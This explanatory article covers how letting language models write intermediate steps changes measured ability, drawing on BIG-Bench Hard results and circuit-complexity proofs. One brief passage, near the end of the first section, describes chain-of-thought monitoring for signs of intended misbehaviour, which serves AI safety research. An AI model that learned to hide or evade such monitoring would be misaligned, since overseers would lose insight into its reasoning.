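# Whether letting a model reason step by step changes what counts as its ability

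## Answering at once and reasoning first

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Given a question, it can answer immediately or write out intermediate steps first. On many tasks, the two methods give very different results. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (2025), Greenblatt reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45% of 907 mostly easy competition mathematics problems when it had to answer immediately, and 90.6% when it had 12,000 tokens to reason first. Whether the lower figure measures the model's ability or only its performance under a restriction depends partly on how such a network produces text.

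### Tokens, forward passes and written steps

A model handles text as tokens, which can be words, pieces of words, digits or punctuation marks. It produces each token through a forward pass, which runs all the text so far through a stack of layers. Each layer works on the output of the layer below, and the top of the stack yields a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software then picks one. Nearly all leading models are transformers, which have a fixed number of layers, so a hard question goes through exactly as many as an easy one. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (Kurtulush, 2026) tested three small open models with 28, 32 and 64 layers.

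Layers are a crude measure of depth, since each contains many operations. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) instead count the longest chain of elementary operations in which each depends on the result of the one before. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, they calculate an upper bound of 11,662 operations for the longest text the model accepts. Almost all of these come from the network itself, and doubling the length of the text adds only 20. A pass performs a great many operations in parallel, but it cannot lengthen the chain when a problem needs more sequential steps. Theorists such as Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, have proved limits on what a network of fixed depth can compute in a single pass.

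After each pass, the software appends the new token to the text and runs the network again on the longer text, so the token produced at the top of the stack goes back through every layer from the bottom. Later passes can also use what the network computed internally at earlier tokens, but a layer can use only what lower layers produced there, so this route never carries a result back to the start of the stack. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that written tokens are the only way for information to get from later layers to earlier ones. They compare the chain of thought, the intermediate steps a model writes before its answer, to working memory. The tokens can hold partial sums, loop counters or flags (*Tokenization Constraints in LLMs*, 2025). A model that writes before it answers therefore gets more steps in sequence and a record of results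 that it can consult as it continues.

### One expression worked both ways

One of Greenblatt's test sets consists of arithmetic expressions in the notation of the programming language Python, for example:

`(77 - -56) - (-65 - (((-35 * 23) // 30) * -68))`

The double slash means division rounded down to a whole number. Five of the six operations form a chain in which each needs the result of the one before. The product of −35 and 23 is divided by 30, the quotient is multiplied by −68, and so on outwards to the last subtraction. Only 77 − −56 can be calculated in parallel.

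If the model must answer at once, the next token it writes has to begin the right number. It can start some of the work while it is still processing the expression, but it must compute all five dependent results, one after another, in a single pass through its layers, and none of them appears in the text.

With the steps written down, the same calculation looks like this:

- −35 × 23 = −805
- −805 // 30 = −27
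- −27 × −68 = 1836
- −65 − 1836 = −1901
- 77 − −56 = 133
- 133 − −1901 = 2034

Each line now calls for one operation on two numbers that are already in the text. Writing out the steps doesn't guarantee a right answer. A model that rounds −26.83 towards zero, to −26, and makes no other mistake will arrive at 1966. A tester can find that mistake by reading the steps, but couldn't identify it from the answer alone.

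### How testers enforce a direct answer

The simplest way to get an answer without reasoning is to ask for one. Greenblatt told the model to answer immediately, with "No explanation, no words, no reasoning, just the number", and put ten solved examples with bare answers before the question. For Anthropic's models he also used prefilling, in which the tester writes the opening of the model's reply. He opened the reply with "Answer:" so that the model would continue with the number. Where a developer did not offer prefilling, he put "Answer:" at the end of the question, which constrains the model less because its reply still starts empty.

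To make models answer at once, Kurtulush combined an instruction with a cap on response length. The cap was 32 tokens for grade-school word problems and multiple-choice questions and 64 for harder mathematics, compared with 2,048 when the models could reason first. Qwen-2.5-7B, the smallest of the three models, solved 23% of the word problems in the benchmark GSM8K under the shorter cap and 91% when it could reason first. Kurtulush recounts that GSM8K's creators used a more drastic method in 2021. They trained a model to output only final answers, and its accuracy fell from 20.6% to 5.2%.

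None of these methods guarantees a single forward pass. Each token of an answer takes one pass, and the number of tokens depends on how the model divides up text. Anthropic says the tokenizer it introduced with Claude Opus 4.7 produces roughly 30% more tokens for the same text. A direct answer therefore means an answer with no intermediate steps written first, however many passes it takes. The difference from a single pass is slight for a short number but larger for a computer program, because every line the model writes becomes input for the next. Kurtulush had to allow 256 tokens for programming tasks and concedes that the restriction is looser there.

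Many recent models also have a setting that switches reasoning off, but this is often not the cleanest way to get direct answers. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) tested Qwen3-8B, an open model with thinking and non-thinking modes, on problems from AIME, a demanding American school competition. In non-thinking mode, the model left its reasoning block empty but still wrote an average of 4,062 tokens per answer, including remarks such as "wait". It got 24% of the problems right, compared with 63% in thinking mode, where it used 11,394 tokens. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) describes the non-thinking mode of such models as a softened form of thinking. A score from that mode is weak evidence of how well a model answers directly unless the tester has also counted the tokens.

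Several of the strongest current models no longer let users turn reasoning off. Claude Fable 5.2 always has thinking available and returns an error if a request tries to disable it or to prefill the reply. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* says that an instruction such as "answer directly without deliberating" does not stop the model from thinking at medium effort or above, although it usually worked on the model's predecessor. OpenAI's developer guide to reasoning models lists GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol as rejecting a request for no reasoning. Other current models still allow it. Claude Haiku 5.5 accepts a request to turn thinking off if effort is set no higher than "high", according to the *Thinking* page of Anthropic's developer documentation. Outside testers can also use open models, where they control the software that picks the tokens.

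### Reasoning models and effort settings

Earlier language models usually wrote a chain of thought only when a user asked for the steps or showed them a few worked solutions. Reasoning models have had further training to write one before they answer. In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) describe this training as typically starting with curated examples of step-by-step reasoning, followed by reinforcement learning, a method that strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward, on problems with checkable answers. Korbak and colleagues point out that the reward in the reinforcement stage depends on the final answer, so the training shapes the reasoning only through its contribution to getting that answer right.

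The tokens that make up this reasoning are called reasoning tokens, whether or not the user sees them. OpenAI does not show them and Anthropic returns at most a summary, but both companies charge for them as output. The number of reasoning tokens depends partly on a reasoning effort setting, which on OpenAI's models can range from "none" through "low" and "medium" to "max", although not every model accepts every level. Anthropic has one control for whether the model may think before answering and another, effort, for how much work goes into the whole response. Within these settings, the model adapts to the request and may skip reasoning on a simple one. Allowing a model to reason therefore does not guarantee that it will, and a high effort setting does not fix the amount of reasoning. A token budget is a hard limit on the number of tokens the model may write, and on these models it covers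 both the reasoning and the answer.

### Three readings of a failure

The inability reading is that a model that fails a task without reasoning cannot do the task. Rewording the prompt, raising the effort or allowing another 10,000 tokens should then leave the score roughly unchanged, because a model that lacks the knowledge or the method will write out steps and get them wrong. A rise from 23% to 91% on the same problems refutes this form of the reading.

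A narrower version of the view survives, on which the forward pass, or the few passes that a short answer takes, lacks the ability. If it is correct, no choice of words will help much while the answer comes first, any change that lets the model write steps will help, and the benefit will grow with the number of steps that depend on one another. Kurtulush found the last of these patterns. Accuracy without reasoning fell as problems needed more dependent steps, while accuracy with reasoning stayed about level. Philosophical accounts of ability differ on whether a limit on the pass is also a limit on the model's ability.

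According to the default reading, the model could have reasoned to the right answer but doesn't do so unless prompted. Given a plain question and ample room to reason, it still answers immediately and incorrectly. A short prompt to reason, with no information about the problem, should then raise the score considerably. A larger token budget alone should have no effect, since the model stops long before it reaches the limit. Switching on a reasoning mode should raise the score as the prompt does, and the failure should disappear from later models once their developers have trained them to reason without being asked.

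On the configuration reading, the cause lies in the test. An instruction, answer format, setting or token limit prevented reasoning that the task needed and that the model would otherwise have carried out. If so, removing the obstacle should be enough without any encouragement to reason, and encouragement should achieve little while the obstacle remains. For example, telling a model to think carefully is no use if its output stops after 32 tokens. Such obstacles can be easy to miss. OpenAI warns that a reasoning model may use up its entire output limit before any visible text appears, and advises developers to reserve at least 25,000 tokens when they start experimenting. A marking script would normally record the resulting empty reply as a wrong answer. Default settings can also prevent reasoning. According to Microsoft's *ReasoningEffort type*, GPT-5.1 does not reason by default, while earlier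 models in the series default to medium effort. A tester who switched from one of those models to GPT-5.1 by changing only the name in a script would be comparing a model that reasons with one that does not.

A tester can distinguish the default reading from the configuration reading by lifting every restriction without encouraging the model to reason. If the model then reasons and succeeds, the restrictions caused its earlier failure. If it keeps answering at once and failing until someone suggests working through the problem, the default reading is better supported.

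The same failure can have more than one explanation. Greenblatt's prompt deliberately blocked written reasoning, which explains why Claude Opus 4.5 wrote no steps but not why it did so much worse without them. In Kurtulush's tests, forbidding written reasoning lowered Qwen-2.5-7B's score by 68 percentage points on GSM8K but by less than five on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects from law to elementary mathematics. Kurtulush allows that memorised test questions may partly explain why the MMLU loss was so small, but the contrast is hard to explain by the prohibition alone, so the tasks must also differ in how much they depend on written steps.

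Korbak and colleagues draw a related distinction between necessity, where a model cannot complete a task without thinking out loud, and propensity, where it merely tends to do so. Necessity corresponds to the narrower inability reading. The default reading describes a model that needs to think out loud but does not tend to. Training can alter the propensity, which complicates comparisons between versions of a model. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) studied models that can answer with or without thinking, after reinforcement learning with thinking switched off. Their scores without thinking rose, but much of the gain came from reasoning behaviour that had leaked across from the thinking mode. The paper recommends asking separately whether training adds a capability and whether it changes how the model accesses one it already had.

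### Competence and performance

Cognitive scientists have long separated what a system can do from what it does on a given occasion, a distinction that goes back to the linguist Noam Chomsky. In terms that fit machines, Millière and Rathkopf define performance as how closely a system's behaviour meets a standard of success on a task, and competence as its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. Cheating can let a student perform well without competence, and panic can make a competent student fail. Millière and Rathkopf also describe a student who cannot solve a problem mentally but succeeds immediately with pen and paper, and they regard a small reasoning budget as the same kind of constraint as having to work mentally. A model that fails a task can succeed when allowed a longer chain of thought, so they argue that failure under a low budget is not reliable evidence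 that the model lacks competence. The argument is a persuasive warning against hasty conclusions. But it leaves open which test conditions, such as the prompt, sampling method and token budget, count as ideal, and whether pen and paper are part of the student's competence or add to it.

The choice between readings matters in practice because developers and outside evaluators use test scores to predict how a model will perform in use. If the deployed model reasons and the test forbade reasoning, the score can be far too low. Some evaluators avoid this by testing at the highest setting. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that the research group Epoch AI ran every model in that mathematics comparison at maximum reasoning effort. The direct-answer score is more relevant for other uses. OpenAI suggests setting reasoning effort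 to "none" for voice applications and simple classification, on models that still accept it, and a score obtained at maximum effort would overstate how well a model performs in those roles. Direct-answer tests also matter for safety. Korbak and colleagues want monitors to read chains of thought for signs of intended misbehaviour. Such monitoring is most dependable for tasks that a model cannot do without writing down its reasoning, and direct-answer tests help identify those tasks.

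## BIG-Bench Hard: tasks models failed until they wrote out steps

In 2021, a large language model could often write a short program to solve a problem but usually failed to predict what the same program would output. Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021), in *Show Your Work*, attributed this partly to testers asking for the result in one forward pass. They left the network as it was and changed the task so that the model could write intermediate results before answering, in text they called a scratchpad.

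### Scratchpads for sums and programs

Their simplest test was long addition. They took models with between 2 million and 1 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers whose count measures a model's size, and trained them further on 100,000 sums of numbers with up to eight digits. Some models trained only on the sums and answers, while others also had the schoolbook procedure written out in a scratchpad. For 29 + 57, the scratchpad showed that 9 + 7 gives 6 with 1 to carry, then that 2 + 5 + 1 gives 8, followed by the answer, 86. Above a certain size, models with a scratchpad could do the task, while models without one failed even at 1 billion parameters. On sums of nine- and ten-digit numbers, longer than any in the training data, models without a scratchpad failed completely, while the accuracy of models with one rose steadily with size.

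The written procedure also gave those models more information to learn from, which might have explained their advantage. To check, Nye and colleagues took models that had learned to use the scratchpad and retrained them to give the sum directly. The earlier training brought no significant benefit. Retraining may have erased some of what the models had learned, but the result suggests that they needed to write the steps when answering, as the narrower inability reading predicts.

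For programs, the model used the scratchpad to write a trace, which listed the value of every variable after each line of code. A model with 137 billion parameters predicted the output of 11% of simple artificial programs directly and 26.5% with a trace, under a slightly looser marking rule. Further training raised these figures to 20% and 41.5%. Results were more mixed for programs written by people, because a trace is of little use to a model that can't yet write it correctly. After training on only 374 programming tasks, the model got every test case right for 10.3% of programs when it answered directly and for 5.1% when it wrote a trace. Traces gave better results than direct answers only after the researchers added 17,000 programs that the model had generated to the training data. With traces, the model then reached 17.3%, and 26.6% with still more training data.

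### Worked examples in the prompt

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, got models to write steps without training them further. They started from few-shot prompting, which places a few solved examples before the question. Normally each example consists of a question and a bare answer. In few-shot chain-of-thought prompting, the working comes between the two. The researchers wrote eight such examples by hand and used the same eight for most of their mathematical word problems. One of their illustrations, condensed here, shows both prompts and both outputs:

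| | Direct-answer prompt | Chain-of-thought prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Solved example: Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. How many does he have? | 11 | He starts with 5. Two cans of 3 make 6. 5 + 6 = 11, so the answer is 11. |
| New question | A cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6. How many does it have? | The same |
| Model's output | 27 | 23 − 20 = 3 apples remain. 3 + 6 = 9, so the answer is 9. |

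On the grade-school problems of GSM8K, changing the prompt raised the score of Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM from 17.9% to 56.9%, and that of the largest GPT-3 model from 15.6% to 46.9%. On problems that need a single operation, PaLM scored 94.1% with both prompts. Wei and colleagues concluded that the standard prompt gives only "a lower bound on the capabilities of large language models". They left open whether the network was really reasoning.

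### Twenty-three tasks below the human average

BIG-Bench is a collection of more than 200 language tasks contributed by researchers at many institutions. In *Challenging BIG-Bench Tasks and Whether Chain-of-Thought Can Solve Them*, Suzgun, Scales and colleagues (2022) selected 23 tasks that models had failed and called the set BIG-Bench Hard. According to *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues, 2023), each task had to have a human baseline, at least 103 examples, no more than three subtasks, and answers that a program could mark by multiple choice or exact match. The best reported model also had to have failed to beat the average human rater on it. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that the set has 6,511 questions, with up to 250 for each task or subtask, and that its human scores come from people with relevant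 expertise.

Suzgun and colleagues tested PaLM and two OpenAI models, InstructGPT and the code-trained Codex, with and without worked steps. When Schaeffer and colleagues replotted the data, they found that Codex had gained the most, mainly through large improvements on algorithmic tasks. Li, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Chain of Code*, repeated the comparison with a newer OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, and published its score on every task. The prompt contained three solved examples from the same task. With bare answers, the model beat the average rater on 6 of the 23 tasks. With worked steps, it did so on 15. These are some of the scores, in per cent:

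| Task | Average rater | Direct answer | With written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web of Lies | 81 | 54 | 100 |
| Navigate | 82 | 58 | 94 |
| Tracking Shuffled Objects | 65 | 25 | 72 |
| Object Counting | 86 | 30 | 82 |
| Multi-Step Arithmetic | 10 | 0 | 48 |
| Formal Fallacies | 91 | 56 | 56 |
| Ruin Names | 78 | 76 | 70 |
| All 23 tasks | 68 | 55 | 72 |

In Web of Lies, each person in a chain says whether the previous one lies, and the model must work out whether the last one tells the truth. Direct answers were barely better than chance on this task, where guessing would score 50%, and on Tracking Shuffled Objects, where it would score 23%. In both tasks the model has to update a record several times, and losing track once can make the final answer wrong. Someone who saw only the direct scores could reasonably but wrongly have concluded that the model had no grasp of these tasks.

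The human average is an uneven standard, however. On Multi-Step Arithmetic, the average rater scored 10% and the best only 25%, so a model could beat people and still get most answers wrong. Written steps also helped much less on tasks that depend on judgements about language. The model's average rose from 41% to 71% across the 11 algorithmic tasks, but only from 67% to 74% across the other 12. Its score did not change on Formal Fallacies, which asks whether an argument is valid, and it fell on Ruin Names, which asks whether an edit to a name is funny. A lack of written steps therefore cannot be the main cause of failure on those two tasks, at least for this model.

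Written steps could also help a model without making it reliable. Li and colleagues asked GPT-4 which holiday falls 314 days after Valentine's Day in 2024. The correct answer is Christmas Eve. When GPT-4 answered directly, it never got this right, and 35% of its answers were Christmas, one day too late. When the prompt told it to work step by step, it answered correctly 35% of the time.

### Small models wrote steps and still failed

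The benefit depended heavily on model size. On GSM8K, Wei and colleagues found that worked examples raised the score of PaLM with 62 billion parameters from 9.6% to 29.9%, but lowered the score of the 8-billion-parameter version from 4.9% to 4.1%. The score of a GPT-3 model with 6.7 billion parameters also fell, from 4.0% to 2.4%. The small models wrote fluent but illogical steps, and many of their outputs repeated themselves or never reached an answer.

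Larger models also made mistakes that room to write more steps would not have fixed. One problem asks how many 6-inch pieces someone can cut from a 4-foot wire. The 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM multiplied 4 by 6 and answered 24, while the 540-billion-parameter version converted 4 feet to 48 inches and divided by 6. The smaller model's mistake is consistent with it lacking the ability to solve the problem.

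BIG-Bench Hard shows a similar pattern. Li and colleagues tested four OpenAI models of different sizes, and only the largest benefited from writing out steps. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) gives scores for Flan-PaLM, a version of PaLM with extra training on instructions. In one block of nine tasks and subtasks, writing out steps lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's score on six and the 62-billion-parameter model's score on eight.

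Wei and colleagues estimated that chains of thought begin to help at around 100 billion parameters, although their own 62-billion-parameter PaLM had already gained on GSM8K. The figure described the models of 2022 and has not held for later ones. Qwen-2.5-7B, which gained so much from reasoning in Kurtulush's tests on the same benchmark, has only about 7 billion parameters. Being allowed to reason helps a model that can produce mostly correct steps, and training can teach a fairly small model to do that.

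### Whether the examples teach the method

A sceptic could object that worked examples show the model how to solve a task as well as letting it reason. Wei and colleagues concede this for their simplest tasks, such as joining the last letters of the words in a name. The examples set out the whole procedure, and the model only has to repeat it with new letters. The content of the examples can also determine whether the model succeeds. When the researchers tried to get a model to reverse a list of five items, two of them could not write examples that worked, but a third wrote examples that let the model solve the task perfectly.

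Li and colleagues took the three examples in the prompt from other BIG-Bench Hard tasks, so that they showed what a step-by-step answer looks like but not how to solve the problem at hand. The gain from written steps shrank from 17 percentage points to 5 for text-davinci-003, but only from 19 to 14 for GPT-4. The older model apparently relied on the examples for much of the method. GPT-4 relied on them far less, and it gained 8 points with no examples, just an instruction to think step by step.

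Showing the model the method is not enough either. Wei and colleagues moved the working in each example to after the answer, so the prompt still showed the method but the model had to answer first. LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion parameters, then solved 6.1% of GSM8K, compared with 6.5% when the examples gave only answers and 14.3% when the working came first. On another task, which asks whether a coin is still heads up after several people have flipped it or left it alone, LaMDA scored 99.6% with the working first and 50.2%, no better than guessing, with the working last.

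In *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Wang, Min and colleagues (2022) gave a model examples with invalid working. In one example, Leah has 32 chocolates, her sister has 42 and they eat 35. The valid working adds 32 and 42 and subtracts 35, leaving 39. The corrupted version subtracts 32 from 42, adds 35 and then subtracts 6, a number that appears nowhere in the problem, to reach the same answer. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 solved 39.5% of a sample of GSM8K problems after corrupted examples, compared with 48.5% after valid ones and 15.4% after examples that gave only the answer. When it answered correctly after corrupted examples, its own steps were almost always valid.

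Other changes to the examples lowered accuracy much more. Shuffling the steps reduced it to 23.1%. Replacing them with steps unrelated to the example's question reduced it to 11%, below the score with examples that gave only answers. Wang and colleagues infer that the model had already acquired much of its reasoning ability in its original training, and that the examples may mainly show it what format to use, with steps that are in order and relevant to the question.

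Critics objected that such findings came from a few fairly easy tasks, so Schaeffer and colleagues corrupted the examples for all 23 tasks of BIG-Bench Hard and tested Codex. With the corrupted examples, its average accuracy was close to its accuracy with valid ones and better than with examples that gave only answers. One example evaluates the logical expression `not ( ( not not True ) )`. In the valid version, the two inner negations cancel and the result is False. The corrupted version also reaches False, but by dropping negations on the grounds that English doesn't permit several in a row. While preparing these prompts, the researchers found that the worked examples behind the original gains already contained errors for at least three tasks. One of them multiplied −61 by −3 and got 123.

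These experiments make it unlikely that the models depended on copying valid inferences from the prompt, but the models may still have learned something from the examples. Corrupted steps lowered text-davinci-002's score by nine points. The corrupted logic example also correctly states that brackets come first and that "not" takes precedence over "and" and "or", which is much of the method for solving the task. Schaeffer and colleagues tested only Codex, with one set of corrupted examples, and marked only its final answers, so it may have written valid steps or reached the right answers some other way.

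The comparison also does not clearly separate the default reading from the configuration reading. If the examples mainly set a format, the larger models already had much of the method and lacked a cue to use it. But the direct-answer prompt encouraged bare answers by showing the model several answers without the steps, so these scores do not show what the model would have done without examples.

### The harder successor

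The leading models now score almost perfectly on many BIG-Bench Hard tasks, so the benchmark no longer separates them. Its successor, BIG-Bench Extra Hard, replaces each of the 23 tasks with a much harder one that tests a similar skill. According to LLM Stats' leaderboard page *BIG-Bench Extra Hard*, the best models at first averaged between 9.8% and 44.8%. By May 2026, the highest of the nine scores on the page was 74.4%, from Gemma 4 31B, a Google model with less than a tenth of the parameters of the largest PaLM.

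Smaller models still do badly. *ReSyn* (2026) tested models of around 7 billion parameters and found that a standard instruction-tuned one did worse than always giving the most common answer for each task. A model trained on automatically generated reasoning problems scored about 27% higher than that model in relative terms, but still only 14.29%.

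## Composing permutations: what one pass cannot compute and written steps can

Tracking Shuffled Objects was one of the BIG-Bench Hard tasks on which direct answers did little better than guessing. In it, people swap items in pairs, and the model must work out who ends up with what. Theorists study a simpler version, in which the model gets five objects and a list of rearrangements and must find the final order. This task requires combining steps but no knowledge or judgement, and mathematicians have known since the 1980s how hard it is for a machine that works in parallel.

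### A short instance

Suppose the objects start in the order A B C D E. Each rearrangement is a list of five numbers, which give the old places of the objects in their new order. Thus 2 3 1 4 5 moves the object in second place to the front, the one in third place to second and the one in first place to third, and leaves the other two where they are. Here are four rearrangements, with the running order after each:

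| Step | Rearrangement | Running order |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | A B C D E |
| 1 | 2 3 1 4 5 | B C A D E |
| 2 | 1 2 4 5 3 | B C D E A |
| 3 | 5 1 3 4 2 | A B D E C |
| 4 | 2 1 3 5 4 | B A D C E |

Anyone who writes down the current order after each rearrangement has to apply only one rearrangement at a time and can forget the earlier ones. Counting how often each rearrangement occurs is not enough to find the final order, because applying the first two in the opposite order would give B D A E C instead of B C D E A.

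Several people working together could finish sooner. One combines the first two rearrangements into 2 3 4 5 1 while another combines the last two into 1 5 3 2 4, and applying the two results in order again gives B A D C E. Four rearrangements take two rounds of pairing, eight take three and 1,000 take ten. The number of rounds is the base-2 logarithm of the number of rearrangements, rounded up. It grows slowly as rearrangements are added, whereas a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

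S5 is the group of all 120 rearrangements of five objects, and the word problem for S5 is the task of composing a list of those rearrangements.

### Circuits of fixed depth

Theorists use Boolean circuits to describe how much a machine can do in parallel. A circuit is a loop-free network of gates, each of which computes a 0 or a 1 from its inputs. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one is, and a NOT gate reverses its single input. The size of a circuit is its number of gates. Its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output, which is the time the circuit takes if every gate works as soon as its inputs are ready. Each circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so solving a problem takes a family of circuits, one for each input length n.

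Four classes of problem matter here. In the first three, the number of gates can grow no faster than a polynomial in n, such as n² or n³, which rules out a circuit that lists every possible input.

- AC0 contains the problems that circuits can solve at a constant depth, however long the input, if AND and OR gates may take any number of inputs.
- TC0 also allows majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1.
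- NC1 allows the depth to grow in proportion to log n, but each gate may take at most two inputs.
- P contains the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that is polynomial in n, even if each step depends on the one before.

Each class contains the ones listed above it, provided that a single simple program can generate the circuits for every length. AC0 is smaller than TC0, because a TC0 family can tell whether a string has an even number of 1s and no AC0 family can. Most theorists believe TC0 is smaller than NC1, but no one has proved it.

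A transformer of fixed depth falls within TC0 because constant-depth threshold circuits, the kind with majority gates, can do the arithmetic in its layers. In each layer, attention takes weighted averages over the tokens so far, and a feedforward network then transforms the result for each token separately. Both steps consist of multiplying, dividing and adding numbers. Threshold circuits can do this at constant depth, including adding n numbers at once, if the length of each number in bits grows only in proportion to log n. Each layer then corresponds to a circuit of constant depth, and a fixed number of layers still has constant depth. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) start from this result, which they had proved earlier. They choose logarithmic precision because it is just enough for a network to represent positions in the text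 and take averages over all of it.

The permutation task is in NC1, since pairing takes about log n rounds. In 1986 David Barrington proved that it is also among the hardest problems in NC1. A constant-depth circuit can translate any instance of an NC1 problem into a list of rearrangements of five objects that restores their original order exactly when the answer is yes. If TC0 circuits could solve the permutation task, they could therefore solve every problem in NC1. So unless TC0 equals NC1, no fixed-depth transformer can solve the task at every length without writing steps.

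The argument requires five objects because the task with four can be split into a fixed number of simple stages, such as keeping a running total modulo a prime, while the task with five cannot. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) proves that, under the same conjecture, the word problems an idealised transformer with logarithmic precision can solve at every length are exactly those that split in this way. By this criterion, repeatedly adding 5 to a variable is an easy case, and freely swapping the values of several variables is a hard one.

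Real networks store numbers with a fixed number of bits, which tightens the limit. In their 2024 paper on inherently serial problems, Li and colleagues proved that transformers with constant depth and constant precision can solve only problems in AC0 in one pass. Rounding causes this tighter limit. In bfloat16, the 16-bit format used for Meta's Llama 2, no number lies between 256 and 258, so a total that goes up by one at a time stays at 256 because 257 rounds back down. A network with this arithmetic cannot count correctly once the input is long enough. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) notes that the AC0 limit is less useful for telling one transformer design from another, one reason most theorists still assume logarithmic precision. Under that assumption, Li and colleagues' TC0 proof with rounding after every addition covers fixed-point numbers. They left open whether it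 extends to floating-point numbers, the kind that networks use.

### What written steps add

In the same paper, Li and colleagues show that writing steps removes the limit on depth. For any circuit with T gates, some transformer of constant depth and constant precision gets the same result after about T written steps. In their construction, each written token is the value of one gate. The position encoding, the part of the network that marks where each token stands in the text, also stores the type of the next gate and the locations of its inputs. Attention fetches the two input values, and the feedforward network computes the gate's output, which becomes the next token.

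Their smallest example has two inputs and two gates. Gate 3 reverses input 1, and gate 4 takes the AND of input 2 and gate 3. If the inputs are 0 and 1, the model writes 1 for gate 3 and then 1 for gate 4, which is the answer. The circuit can have any depth, because each value the model writes is available to its first layer on the next pass. A number of steps polynomial in n is therefore enough for every problem in P, and a number proportional to n is enough for the permutation task.

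The construction puts the whole program into the position encodings and allows a different network for each input length. It shows that a shallow network can perform the computation when it can write intermediate steps, which is a much weaker result than showing that a network trained on text contains the program.

Merrill and Sabharwal's construction is closer to practice in one respect, since a single network handles inputs of every length. If t is the number of written steps allowed for an input of length n, their main result is:

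TIME(t) ⊆ CoT(t) ⊆ SPACE(t + log n)

CoT(t) is the set of problems that some transformer can solve with t written steps. TIME(t) is the set that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can solve in a number of steps proportional to t, and SPACE(t) is the set it can solve with memory proportional to t. A ⊆ B means that B contains A.

A Turing machine has a finite number of internal states and a head that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one cell at a time. (The proof allows for several tapes.) Merrill and Sabharwal have the transformer write one token for each step of the machine, recording the new state, the symbol written and the direction the head moved. Since the transformer never copies out the whole tape, it has to work out the symbol under the head from these tokens. Attention adds up the recorded moves to find the head's position, then finds the last step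 at which the head was in that cell and retrieves the symbol written at that step. The feedforward network then applies the machine's rule to produce the next token. The construction for the permutation task is simpler, because the states are the 120 possible orders and each token just names the current one. A list of n rearrangements takes n + 1 steps.

The right-hand side of the formula sets an upper limit. A machine simulating a transformer that writes t tokens needs only enough memory to store those tokens, plus a little working space for each pass, so the transformer cannot solve any problem that requires more memory than that.

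The benefit depends on how fast the number of steps grows with the problem:

| Written steps | What a transformer can solve | Steps if n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 | 0 |
| About log n | Still only problems in TC0 | 10 |
| About n | Every task with a fixed, finite set of states, including the permutation task | 1,000 |
| About n² | Also whether a route leads from one point to another in a network of one-way links | 1,000,000 |
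| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P | |

In the second row, a logarithmic number of written steps doesn't help because it allows too few different chains. If each step writes one of two symbols, log n steps allow only n chains, and a circuit can check them all in parallel and keep the consistent one without needing more depth as n grows. Merrill and Sabharwal proved a slightly weaker limit for this case and had found no concrete reasoning problem for which a logarithmic number of steps would help. Li and colleagues proved the stronger limit. To exceed it, a chain of thought has to grow faster than logarithmically with the size of the problem, and later work has proved minimum numbers of reasoning tokens for particular tasks.

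### Networks trained on the task

Li and colleagues tested their theory by training transformers from scratch on four tasks for a million steps, with 64 fresh examples at each step. They varied the number of layers and the length of the problems. One task, adding numbers modulo 7 or modulo 2, is easy to do in parallel, and the other three are thought to require sequential steps.

The first of those three was composing permutations of five objects. Without written steps, the networks mostly got about 20% of the positions in the final order right, the same as guessing among five objects. With written steps, they could do the task.

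The second task was iterated squaring, in which the network repeatedly squares a number, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by a prime. Starting from 5 with the prime 23, the results are 2, 4, 16 and 3. Cryptographers rely on the belief that using more processors cannot speed up this calculation when the divisor is the product of two large primes. Li and colleagues concede that their version, which uses a single prime below 1,000, does not meet those conditions. The task was still hard for networks to learn without written steps, although a single layer can in principle do it with them.

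In the third task, the network read a description of a randomly generated circuit and had to give the value of its last gate. This problem is as hard as any in P, so if it could be solved in TC0, every problem in P could be.

On all three tasks, written steps always gave better results, especially for shallow networks. Networks that wrote steps succeeded once their depth passed a small threshold, while those that didn't needed to be very deep or failed altogether. On modular addition, by contrast, shallow networks did well without written steps on sequences of moderate length.

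The written steps also gave the networks more information to learn from. To control for this, Li and colleagues trained a third set of networks to output the partial results while reading the problem, without being able to read them back. This helped somewhat, but on the three sequential tasks it never did as well as writing the steps. To score written steps, they gave each network the correct chain up to each token and counted a success only if it predicted every next token correctly. The measure is fair because a network that passes will also produce the whole chain by itself if it always picks its most likely token.

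The failures without steps do not mean that one pass can never handle a long list. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, asked how many layers a list of a given length requires. Their answer uses the pairing method, with a few layers for each round. A network with 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers, where the brackets mean rounding up, has suitable weights for every list of up to n rearrangements. By this formula, 32 layers are enough for 64 rearrangements and 80 layers for 262,144. (The paper's introduction gives 107 and 440,000, which leave out the rounding.)

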